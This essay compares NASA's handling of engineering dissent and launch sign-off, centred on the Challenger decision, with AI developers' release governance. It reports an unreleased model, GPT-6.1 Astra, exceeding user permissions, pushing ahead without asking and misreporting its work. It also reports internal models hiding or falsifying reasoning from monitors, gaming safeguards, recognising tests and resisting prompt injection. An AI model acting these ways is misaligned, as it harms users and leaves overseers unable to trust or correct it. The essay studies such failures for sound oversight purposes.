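The summary also overuses the word "significant," which appears in some form ten times in seven points, twice as often as on the Columbia slide. Sometimes the word obscures good news. The summary describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads. According to the body of the card, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks planted in third-party content, up from 96.23 percent, so the share that succeeded fell to about one-eighteenth of what it had been. Few readers would guess from "significantly" that the improvement was so large. Readers can judge an improvement for themselves when the summary gives a number, such as roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks.

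OpenAI handles the limits of its tests fairly well. It explains that the difficult conversations in one set of tests do not represent ordinary use, and that its jailbreak results cover the model without its other safeguards. It also took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data, so that Astra could not pass merely by having practiced on the same kind of attack.

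On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and to clarify which tests it had built after training. These additions matter because a model may behave well on a test that resembles its training, or because it recognizes that it is being tested, and then behave differently elsewhere. The card's summary now includes a sentence directing readers to these limitations. The safety overview that OpenAI published on launch day has the same seven points as the summary but lacks that sentence, so people who read only the overview see the good alignment results without the qualification.

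OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of the card, where it recorded that it corrected a set of health scores on 22 September after finding a misconfigured test. Anthropic has also published corrections, including one in June to the mismatched risk ratings for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

A card normally accompanies a release, so the public may learn least about the models that companies decide to hold back. OpenAI's reasons for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra came out in a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. According to the extracts in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The bad news reached the people deciding, and they acted on it. People outside the company can't see how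 the researchers presented it, so other developers can't learn from a briefing that worked.

### Late and missing cards

In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without a model card. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March and told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. It published a first card about three weeks after the release, which critics found thin. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a card because it was not a frontier model.

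OpenAI's explanation was consistent with a policy of publishing findings for frontier models, but OpenAI also decides which of its models are frontier models. Google's explanation relied on calling the model "experimental," although the public was already using it. In both cases, a label the company chose determined whether users could read about the risks. OpenAI had similarly labeled ChatGPT a "research preview." A simple fix would be to require a short card whenever outsiders get access to a model, even if the card only explains why the company considers a longer one unnecessary.

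Broader measures of disclosure have also worsened. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index covers training data, computing power and other subjects as well as risk, so a company can score high without explaining its release decisions well.

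### Safety cases

The August 1985 briefing put the warning and the conclusion on the same charts without connecting them. A safety case is meant to prevent that fault. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note the method's history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as one way for AI developers to explain why they decided to develop or deploy a system.

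The writer starts with the claim that the decision depends on and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For the booster, the main claim would have been that no field joint would leak on the next flight. The writer could have supported it by showing either that the first ring would always seal or that the second would seal whenever the first did not. Thiokol's August charts contained the evidence against the second claim. The argument would then have depended on the first ring sealing in any weather NASA was willing to fly in, and the writer would have had to address the bench test at 50 degrees. A list of 14 bullets did not require anyone to connect these two findings.

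OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for frontier training relies on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Its recommendations are specific enough to serve as evidence. Developers would track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested and set a level at which development could not proceed. They would keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its intentions, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines do not cover the decision to release a model. OpenAI acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Zvi, a frequent critic of the company, was not sure that the plan would be enough, but thought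 it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

The main objection to safety cases is that the writer knows from the start what the document is supposed to conclude. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that safety engineers should try to show the opposite. The standard example is the British military's Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case was more elaborate than NASA's charts but failed in the same way. The safety case had recently been completed when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems, the contractor,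 had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and did not make this clear when it presented the work to its customer as finished.

Companies can reduce this danger by having somebody else write the case against launching. That person should see the same evidence but have no responsibility for the launch date, and the executive should read both documents before deciding. Astra's second document would presumably have started with the monitors that the model could evade. In August 1985, much of the case against the booster was already in Boisjoly's memo of 31 July.

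## Recording disagreement

Roger Boisjoly warned about the booster joint again on the evening before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's managers backed him at first but had reversed themselves by midnight. Their recommendation to NASA did not mention that engineers still objected, and the officials who could have stopped the countdown never heard about the argument.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

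After NASA called off that day's launch, Lawrence Wear of Marshall asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold forecast for the night. When the question reached Utah, Robert Ebeling called a meeting of Thiokol engineers. He later told investigators for the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers had been adamant about their concerns, because the forecast was far below anything in their data. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, asked them to recommend a minimum launch temperature and explain their reasoning. He wanted engineers, not program managers, to make the decision.

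NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the launch commit criteria, the conditions that can stop a countdown, set a limit of 31 degrees Fahrenheit for the outside air. His staff had checked the cold against limits for batteries and fuel equipment in the boosters, and at 2:00 p.m. he reported no constraints.

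Participants in the first call, at 5:45 p.m., disagreed about what they had heard. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle projects, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed an answer. Lovingood advised Reinartz to include Marshall's director, William Lucas, in the next call and to prepare to take the matter to Level II. At about 6:30, Lovingood called Reinartz again to say they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Reinartz and Mulloy described the concern to Lucas in his motel room, but Reinartz did not recall passing on Lovingood's advice.

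The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers had faxed about 14 charts, some handwritten. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, so the first ring would take longer to seal. By then the second ring might no longer work as a backup. After 51-C, which launched with its O-rings at 53 degrees, he had seen grease as black as coal between the rings. Someone objected that gas had also got past a ring on 61-A, which flew at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that the evidence on 51-C was much worse. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get better data on the rubber since October.

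Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the written conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching. Mulloy challenged the engineers' reading of the data. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

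Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to confer privately, but the caucus lasted about thirty. About ten engineers sat with four managers. The engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each man stopped when he saw that he was not convincing them. Boisjoly heard no engineer speak in favor of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, gave weight to tests in which a ring had sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend launch.

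Lund testified that Thiokol usually had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and nobody could prove that the joint would fail. He did not notice the change until days later. Mason said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him, but the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer.

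At about 11:00 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation, and Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed. Hardy recalled that there were "no dissenting responses." Boisjoly stayed silent because he had already lost the argument and believed that managers were entitled to decide. Every site had muted its line during the caucus, so Mulloy and Hardy had heard none of it, and Marshall took the silence as agreement. At Hardy's request, Thiokol put the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it after McDonald refused to.

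### How the objection disappeared

Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich at Level II. They told him that bad weather was driving the booster recovery ships toward shore, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later defended the omission by saying that Level III had resolved the issue and that the launch broke no commit criteria and needed no waiver. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, replied that after a two-hour argument about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

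Lucas knew more than Aldrich. At about 5:00 a.m. he learned that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53 degrees, and he saw Kilminster's signed reversal. He took this to mean that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

Lund's chart put the objection in writing, and it had reached both Marshall and Kennedy by fax. But no rule required anyone to send the chart to more senior managers with the reversal, or to record which engineers still agreed with it. Anyone auditing the final document would have seen a contractor recommending launch. The Commission thought NASA would very probably have waited if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

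Reinartz's last question also came too late to bring out the disagreement. To object, the engineers would have had to contradict their own vice presidents in front of the customer, minutes after being overruled in private. Reinartz would have been much more likely to hear their objections if he had asked each engineer by name, or asked Kilminster who still opposed the launch.

### Technical authority and formal dissent at NASA

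After Columbia, investigators recommended that NASA establish an engineering authority independent of the Shuttle program. Under the *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (NASA, 2020), officials in engineering, safety and health now hold technical authority. Their power comes from the Administrator, and their funding does not depend on the program they oversee. They give an independent view of the program's risks and rule on requests to waive technical requirements, but the program manager remains responsible for safety.

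Anyone on a team who dislikes a decision has three choices under the handbook: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. NASA used to call this a dissenting opinion, and changed the name in August 2020. The procedure works as follows:

1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to be recorded and resolved as a formal dissent.
2. Both sides together set down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
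3. They present these jointly to the next level of management.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal one level at a time, as far as the Administrator.

A center director can ask for a faster hearing at any level. Any manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to higher-level managers. According to NASA's older *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the individual decides whether an issue is serious enough for a dissent, but a complaint that amounts to "I would prefer" another choice does not qualify.

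This text may no longer be in force. NASA last revised it in December 2023 with an expiry date of 29 January 2025, though its list of directives gives 30 June 2025. NASA's requirements for space flight projects have their own sections on technical authority and formal dissent, and NASA extended those requirements to 31 January 2026 while it prepared a new edition. All these dates have passed, and NASA may have renewed or replaced the documents since. An agency that depends on this procedure should make the current version easy to identify.

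NASA has also combined two of the jobs that hold this authority. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* dates the change to 22 May 2026, and ExecutiveGov reports that the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, now also serves as chief engineer. In the handbook, engineering authority passes from the Administrator to the associate administrator and then to the chief engineer. With one person in both jobs, an engineer who appeals the chief engineer's decision may not get a separate hearing before the appeal reaches the Administrator. However, the directorates that run missions now report directly to the Administrator. The chief engineer checks their work but neither manages them nor reports to them.

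### The 51-L objection as a formal dissent

The argument of 27 January fits NASA's present form quite easily. The table is an illustration, built from what each side said that night.

| Part of the statement | Possible content for 51-L |
|---|---|
| Agreed facts | The O-rings would be colder than on any earlier flight; gas had got past a ring at 53 degrees on 51-C and at 75 degrees on 61-A |
| The engineers' position | Cold slows the first ring, perhaps until the second can no longer act as a backup |
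| The managers' position | The temperature data are inconclusive; the first ring can survive three times the worst erosion seen; the second will seal if the first does not |
| The engineers' recommendation | Wait until the O-rings reach 53 degrees |
| The managers' recommendation | Launch on 28 January |
| Next person to hear both | Aldrich, at Level II |

Aldrich could have read this in two minutes. He might also have noticed that the managers were relying on the backup O-ring, which NASA had stopped treating as reliable in 1982.

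The procedure might still have failed Boisjoly in three ways. First, he worked for a contractor, and the handbook covers contractors only as far as their contracts provide. Second, a dissenter must give a clear rationale, not "vague or unyielding opposition." A hostile manager could have called Boisjoly's objection vague because he had no number for it. That would have been a mistake, since a lack of data for the planned conditions is a sound reason not to proceed, and the rule would be better if it included this. Third, the handbook's steps do not halt a decision while someone hears an appeal. When the call ended, more than ten hours remained before the scheduled liftoff, enough time to wake Aldrich, but only if somebody had insisted on it.

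### STS-121, Starliner and Artemis II

NASA's clearest example of recorded dissent came in June 2006, at the flight readiness review for the Shuttle flight STS-121. NASA had removed the largest foam ramps from the fuel tank after one shed a big piece the year before, but the smaller ramps that kept ice off the tank's brackets could still break loose. The chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, were both "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign these ramps before the launch.

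Michael Griffin, the NASA Administrator, overruled O'Connor and Scolese. He argued that the foam endangered the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for a rescue if inspection found damage. He also wanted to avoid rushing the remaining flights before the Shuttle's retirement. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objection with the readiness certificate but did not press it further, because they agreed that the crew had a way to get home. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

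The safe landing does not prove Griffin was right, since risky flights usually succeed. But if Discovery had been lost, investigators would have known within a day who had objected, on what grounds, and why Griffin went ahead. Because the two men objected, Griffin also had to give his reasons in public before the launch, when others could still question them. In January 1986, only the people on a telephone call could question the reasons for launching.

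In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. The capsule leaked helium, and several thrusters failed on the approach. Boeing argued that the astronauts could safely return in it. Some NASA engineers doubted that anyone understood the thrusters well enough to predict their behavior on the way down. NASA spent the summer testing and debating, and on 24 August NASA Administrator Bill Nelson announced that Starliner would return without its crew. It landed without trouble in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

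The doubters prevailed, and NASA's managers supported the decision when polled, but the process was worse than that suggests. In February 2026 NASA released an investigation of the flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. People interviewed for the investigation described hostile meetings and said that managers had discounted unwelcome views. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's Administrator, criticized the leadership and decision-making more sharply than the hardware. A final poll can be unanimous even after people have been punished, in small ways, for disagreeing earlier. An auditor who collects only the final poll will miss this, so the record should also include dissents from the preceding weeks.

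The dispute over Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon in more than 50 years, was mostly between NASA and people who had left the agency. In 2022 the Orion capsule returned from an uncrewed test with pieces missing from its heat shield in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it, and decided to fly Artemis II with the same kind of shield but a different path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to rely on the new path.

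Camarda no longer worked for NASA, so he had no right to a formal hearing. Isaacman gave him one anyway in January 2026, at a meeting where NASA's engineers presented their evidence and reporters listened. Camarda remained unconvinced, and Isaacman kept to the plan. The crew flew around the Moon and returned safely in April. Letting reporters attend was unusually open, but it depended on one Administrator's goodwill. A former employee who criticizes an AI company's release likewise has no right to a hearing and no guarantee of being invited to one.

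### What AI developers offer a dissenter

*Stifling Dissent*, a study of dissent channels in United States government agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that only make sure leaders hear about a disagreement from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. NASA's is the second kind. AI developers' channels are mostly for reporting suspected wrongdoing, and whoever receives the report looks into whether someone broke a rule.

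In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that also covers suspected violations of the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's safety policy from the same month let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and the company promised not to retaliate. These channels would help someone who knew that a required test had not been done. They would be less useful for an objection like Boisjoly's, because the launch of 51-L broke no launch commit criterion for the joints and an investigator looking for a violation might have closed his complaint. The testers who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt wrong had the same difficulty.

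SB 53 has protected some AI staff since January 2026. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the statute. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers a problem may have to rely on more general law.

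The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former workers. It requires an organization to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Three months is a reasonable time to investigate misconduct, but a developer may release several models in that period.

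| Channel | Who can use it | What response is due | Tied to a particular launch or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's formal dissent | Team members; contractors where their contracts provide for it | Reasons from each manager who rejects it, and a right of appeal | Yes, if the dissent is about one |
| OpenAI's concerns policy | Employees | Investigation of suspected violations | Not necessarily |
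| SB 53's internal channel | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Monthly updates | No |
| The EU directive | Workers, contractors and former workers | Feedback within three months | No |
| The press | Anyone a reporter finds credible | None | No |

No leading developer's published rules appear to require staff to record a dissent in the release record and answer it before the model is released. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and reasoning, but its framework does not require a member who disagrees to write a separate opinion, or the chief executive to reply to one. Companies may do this privately. Anthropic has come closest in public. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with reviews by METR and by an internal team that had not written the report, which showed where the reviewers disagreed with its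 reasoning. However, the report assessed models already in use, and the reviewers could not hold up a release.

### The staff who went to Axios

On 24 November 2026, a news site reported a much wider disagreement. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, others want the companies to stop training new models altogether, and another group would keep the strongest models for internal use only.

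The sources gave technical reasons. Training by trial and reward makes models better at cheating, including getting around safeguards when that raises their score. The most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a misleading version of it. OpenAI had already reported a milder form of this problem in its system card for Astra. Several employees also said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and staff feared the companies would put profit first.

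OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the proposal to keep models inside the company by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic also said that its responsibility begins in training, that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold models back even if doing so had drawbacks. Both replies describe general policy and don't address specific objections to specific models. That would be hard to do, because the article attributes the objections to unnamed people and does not identify the models.

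The press made the disagreement public, which neither company's release record does, and got a response from each company in the same article. But an auditor can't learn from the article how many people who work on these models disagree with the sources, whether any source had raised the matter internally, or what answer they got. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the safety staff or most of it. Reporters also choose which concerns to print, and they are less likely to print a careful doubt about one test than a fear that a model can never be released.

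The article appeared before any decision to release these models, which is the right time to hear an objection. If either company later releases one, it could publish its own staff's objections with the release, anonymously if they prefer, and answer each in a sentence or two. Readers could then compare the record with what the sources told Mills.

### Too late, and at a cost

Skeptics doubt that formal dissent changes much. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent channel led to a change or to serious reconsideration. In the case of STS-121, Griffin heard the two officials' dissent and launched anyway. Some successes may never become public, because when a manager gives way early, the dissenter has nothing to appeal. But a channel that rarely changes decisions can become a way to let people feel heard without changing the schedule.

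Formal dissent also tends to come late. By the evening of 27 January, thousands of people had planned around a morning launch, and Marshall treated the 53-degree limit as a new, last-minute rule. Boisjoly had written his memo six months earlier, in July 1985. A formal dissent attached to the August briefing, when headquarters agreed to keep flying, would have had a better chance of succeeding than one on the eve of launch. For an AI developer, the equivalent time to dissent is when staff decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, well before anyone has announced a release date.

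People who disagree can also suffer for it. After Boisjoly and McDonald testified, Thiokol changed their duties, and both men saw this as punishment. McDonald regained his standing after the Commission and members of Congress objected, and he went on to lead the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly felt shunned by colleagues and left the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. O'Connor and Scolese did not suffer in the same way, but disagreeing was part of their job and they were too senior to ignore. O'Connor kept his post for another five years, and Scolese became NASA's associate administrator in 2007.

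That difference suggests an easier way to collect dissent than waiting for someone brave enough to start a formal process. Before the meeting, each reviewer would write "release," "do not release" or "not enough evidence," with a reason. Entries could be changed later, but the originals would stay visible. Because everyone would have to write something, objectors would not have to stand out by asking for a special procedure. The person deciding would answer each objection in writing, and the objector would note whether the answer settled it. On 27 January, this would have put Thompson's and Boisjoly's objections on the same page as Kilminster's recommendation, and Lucas would have read them at five the next morning.

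## Signing for the decision

Only Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, signed the recommendation that William Lucas, Marshall's director, read on the morning of Challenger's launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later asked Lucas why he had not told Jesse Moore or Arnold Aldrich that people at Thiokol had opposed launching in the cold. He answered that he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the temperature would not be significant. NASA collected signatures so that somebody would answer for each part of the Shuttle, but this one gave Lucas a reason not to ask further questions.

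### What the signatures for 51-L certified

Kilminster first signed for the flight on 9 January 1986, on a certificate of flight readiness for booster set BI026. In such a certificate, a contractor vouched that its hardware's design and performance were up to standard. On 15 January he and Lawrence Mulloy signed the endorsement, which certified to Level II that the boosters were built and tested.

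So Kilminster vouched for the design while his company was looking for a better joint. He may have been sincere, since Thiokol and Marshall had concluded in August that flights could safely continue. But nobody reading the two papers could tell whether the signers thought the joint was sound or its faults were tolerable.

Moore's directive of 23 January, by contrast, certified that the review had taken place and that 51-L would be ready once staff had closed the remaining work. He had not examined a booster, and nobody expected him to, so his statement was only as reliable as the certificates it was based on.

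The poll on 27 January required no signature. At midday, Mission Management Team members had to answer a direct question about launch constraints, and nobody raised one about the boosters. At the 2:00 p.m. meeting about the cold weather, managers instead asked everyone to review the situation and call if a problem arose, so members could agree by doing nothing.

### McDonald's refusal

The last signature came near midnight, after the teleconference in which Thiokol reversed its advice. Allan McDonald said he had refused to sign the new recommendation, so it had to be signed in Utah. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all of Thiokol's flight readiness papers.

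While Thiokol's managers conferred off the line, McDonald told the NASA managers beside him that he understood the motor to be qualified only between 40 and 90 degrees Fahrenheit. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55. McDonald called this asinine, because that much propellant is so well insulated by its own mass that several hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. On Mulloy's reading, NASA could launch in almost any cold. McDonald also said that if something went wrong, he would not want to tell a board of inquiry that he had approved flying the motor outside its qualified range.

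After the call he argued for canceling because of the cold O-rings, the ice on the pad and the rough seas facing the recovery ships. The NASA managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

In the page he signed, which the Commission reprinted, Kilminster acknowledged that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on 51-C, would take longer to seat and might let more gas past. He then predicted that the motor would not be significantly different from the one on 51-C and recommended launch. Kilminster signed because McDonald refused to, but the refusal did not change the text, which contained neither McDonald's name nor the point about the qualified range. A line on the form for recording who declined to sign, and why, would have preserved his objection.

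### A poll that accepted "maybe"

Rockwell, which built the Orbiter, objected to the launch the next morning, but its objection did not get through either, for a different reason. Crews had left water running on the launch tower to keep the pipes from freezing, and ice had covered the tower. Rockwell's engineers could not predict where the ice would go when the boosters ignited, or whether it would damage the heat shield. Rocco Petrone, the president of its Shuttle division, called his managers in Florida from California and told them to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch.

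At the 9:00 a.m. meeting, Aldrich first asked NASA's engineering managers, who recommended going ahead. He then polled two Rockwell vice presidents. One, Robert Glaysher, recalled answering, "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly." Aldrich remembered Glaysher declining to give an unqualified go, but not asking him to stop the launch. Horace Lamberth, the director of Shuttle engineering at Kennedy, did not hear a "no-go" either. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, admitted that he had never used the words "no-go" in his own call with NASA.

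During Petrone's testimony, General Donald Kutyna told him that people at the launch conferences Kutyna had attended had to answer go or no-go, not "maybe." The Commission judged Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it still called the decision to launch questionable because NASA knew that the ice was an unknown condition. The ice played no part in the accident.

A simple rule would address both faults: the chair should treat any answer other than "go" as "no-go" until the speaker changes it. Aldrich heard a contractor decline to vouch for its own spacecraft, but he still felt "reasonably confident" about proceeding. Under that rule, he would have had to ask Glaysher one more question. He might also have polled Rockwell before its vice presidents heard three NASA officials recommend launching.

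### What happened to the signers

Nobody faced criminal charges over Challenger. NASA took Mulloy off the booster project in the spring of 1986, and he retired that summer. The widow of Michael Smith, Challenger's pilot, later sued both Mulloy and Thiokol. Thiokol moved Kilminster out of the booster program. Moore had already agreed to direct the Johnson Space Center, and he left that post in the autumn. NASA promoted Aldrich, who had not known of the engineers' objections, before the end of the year. Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee without accepting legal liability.

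Only Kilminster signed the recommendation, but four managers had agreed on it. Jerald Mason, who outranked Kilminster and told Robert Lund to put on his management hat, signed nothing. Investigators learned about the other three managers through interviews and testimony, without which Kilminster would have looked solely responsible.

### Who decides at five AI developers

OpenAI's executives make release decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but the board has been able to veto leadership's decisions since the first framework, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The Safety and Security Committee gained the power to delay releases later, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. OpenAI does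 not appear to have disclosed any case in which the board used either power.

The table compares this arrangement with those in the other companies' 2025 frameworks. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and the others may also have changed theirs.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Does a named person sign? | Is the signature published? | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
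| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | Not required by the framework | No | The board; its committee can delay a release |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | Both must approve; no public form | No | No veto stated; the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust are informed |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body that reviews the safety case | Not stated | No | Not stated |
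| Meta | A leadership team, after specialists review the risks | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated; "risk owners" look after particular dangers | Not stated | No | Not stated |

Any of these companies may keep signed approvals in its files. Judging by the published rules, Anthropic came closest to NASA's certificate because it gave the decision to two officeholders the public can identify, chief executive Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. xAI's risk owners resemble NASA's project managers in that each answers for one part of the whole, but their job is to reduce dangers, and the framework did not clearly require their consent before a release.

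In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assigns legal responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's statute, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European code of practice, with the Irish company's board overseeing the risk. OpenAI promises a written justification for accepting a model's risk but does not name anyone who must sign it. This is natural in a document for regulators, since the California statute penalizes developers and not their staff. The document is also a public summary of a fuller European framework, which may assign duties to individuals. NASA, however, wanted Kilminster's signature even though it had a contract with Thiokol as a company.

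In its November 2026 post, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but it does not identify who makes them or who chooses which ones the group sees. If the same manager does both, that manager can keep a decision from the group, much as Stanley Reinartz kept Thiokol's objection from Aldrich. OpenAI could make this clear by listing the determinations that must go to the group and giving the job title of the person who sends them.

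### The end of the Preparedness team

Executives can sign only for what someone has tested, and for almost three years OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for much of that testing. Under the 2023 framework, the team examined what models could do and wrote the reports that the advisory group and leadership relied on. In February 2025, OpenAI still described the team's job as identifying, forecasting and quantifying dangerous capabilities.

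OpenAI reorganized its safety staff in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left the company, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily, reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, chief research officer Mark Chen said the reorganization would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. OpenAI kept its Head of Preparedness post in July but reportedly dissolved the Preparedness team in August.

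OpenAI does not appear to have published who took over each of the team's duties. Judging by who has spoken for the company since the summer, the safety staff under Glaese probably did. In August Glaese explained that staff could not continue training runs until the runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes," as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In September Jain explained why a model would not be released.

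Chen's argument is fair, because testers who join a project early can change the model rather than only block it at the end. But the arrangement reduces independence, since Glaese now answers for both research and safety. NASA separated those two jobs after Columbia, when it gave its technical authorities their own line to the Administrator. The Frontier Governance Framework published in May lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. If nobody holds that post now, OpenAI should name a replacement in the text.

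### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain, by then head of safety systems, announced that OpenAI made the decision because the model overstepped its permissions and misreported its work.

In the statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also said that an agent that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle is lazy and not much use, but one that keeps going may do things its user never allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the fault may have come with an improvement that customers wanted, which would have made the model harder to reject.

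OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October, and it announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The company deserves credit for accepting the awkward timing. The table compares what a signed no-go decision would record with what OpenAI has made public.

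| Part of the record | What is public |
|---|---|
| Decision | No October release; a later one remains possible |
| Person who decided | Not stated; Jain announced it |
| Safety Advisory Group's advice | Not stated |
| Standard the model missed | "The bar," with no figure |
| Evidence | Worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which press accounts did not name; no scores |
| Conditions for release | Not stated, beyond meeting the company's safety standards |

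The missing standard matters most for the next model. If OpenAI released a model that did slightly better on the same two tests, outsiders could not tell whether it had met the standard or the company had lowered it. By contrast, when NASA called off the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, anyone with the wind reading and the limit could check the decision.

It is also unclear which rule OpenAI applied. Exceeding a user's permission and misreporting work fall outside the three areas of capability that the Preparedness Framework tracks, although they bear on the safeguards against misalignment that it requires for some models. OpenAI may have gone beyond its written rules, which is encouraging, but a different executive could follow those rules next time and still not do the same. OpenAI could publish the names of the tests, the scores and the pass marks while keeping the questions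 private, since a model trained on the questions could pass without behaving any better.

### Whether a signature makes people careful

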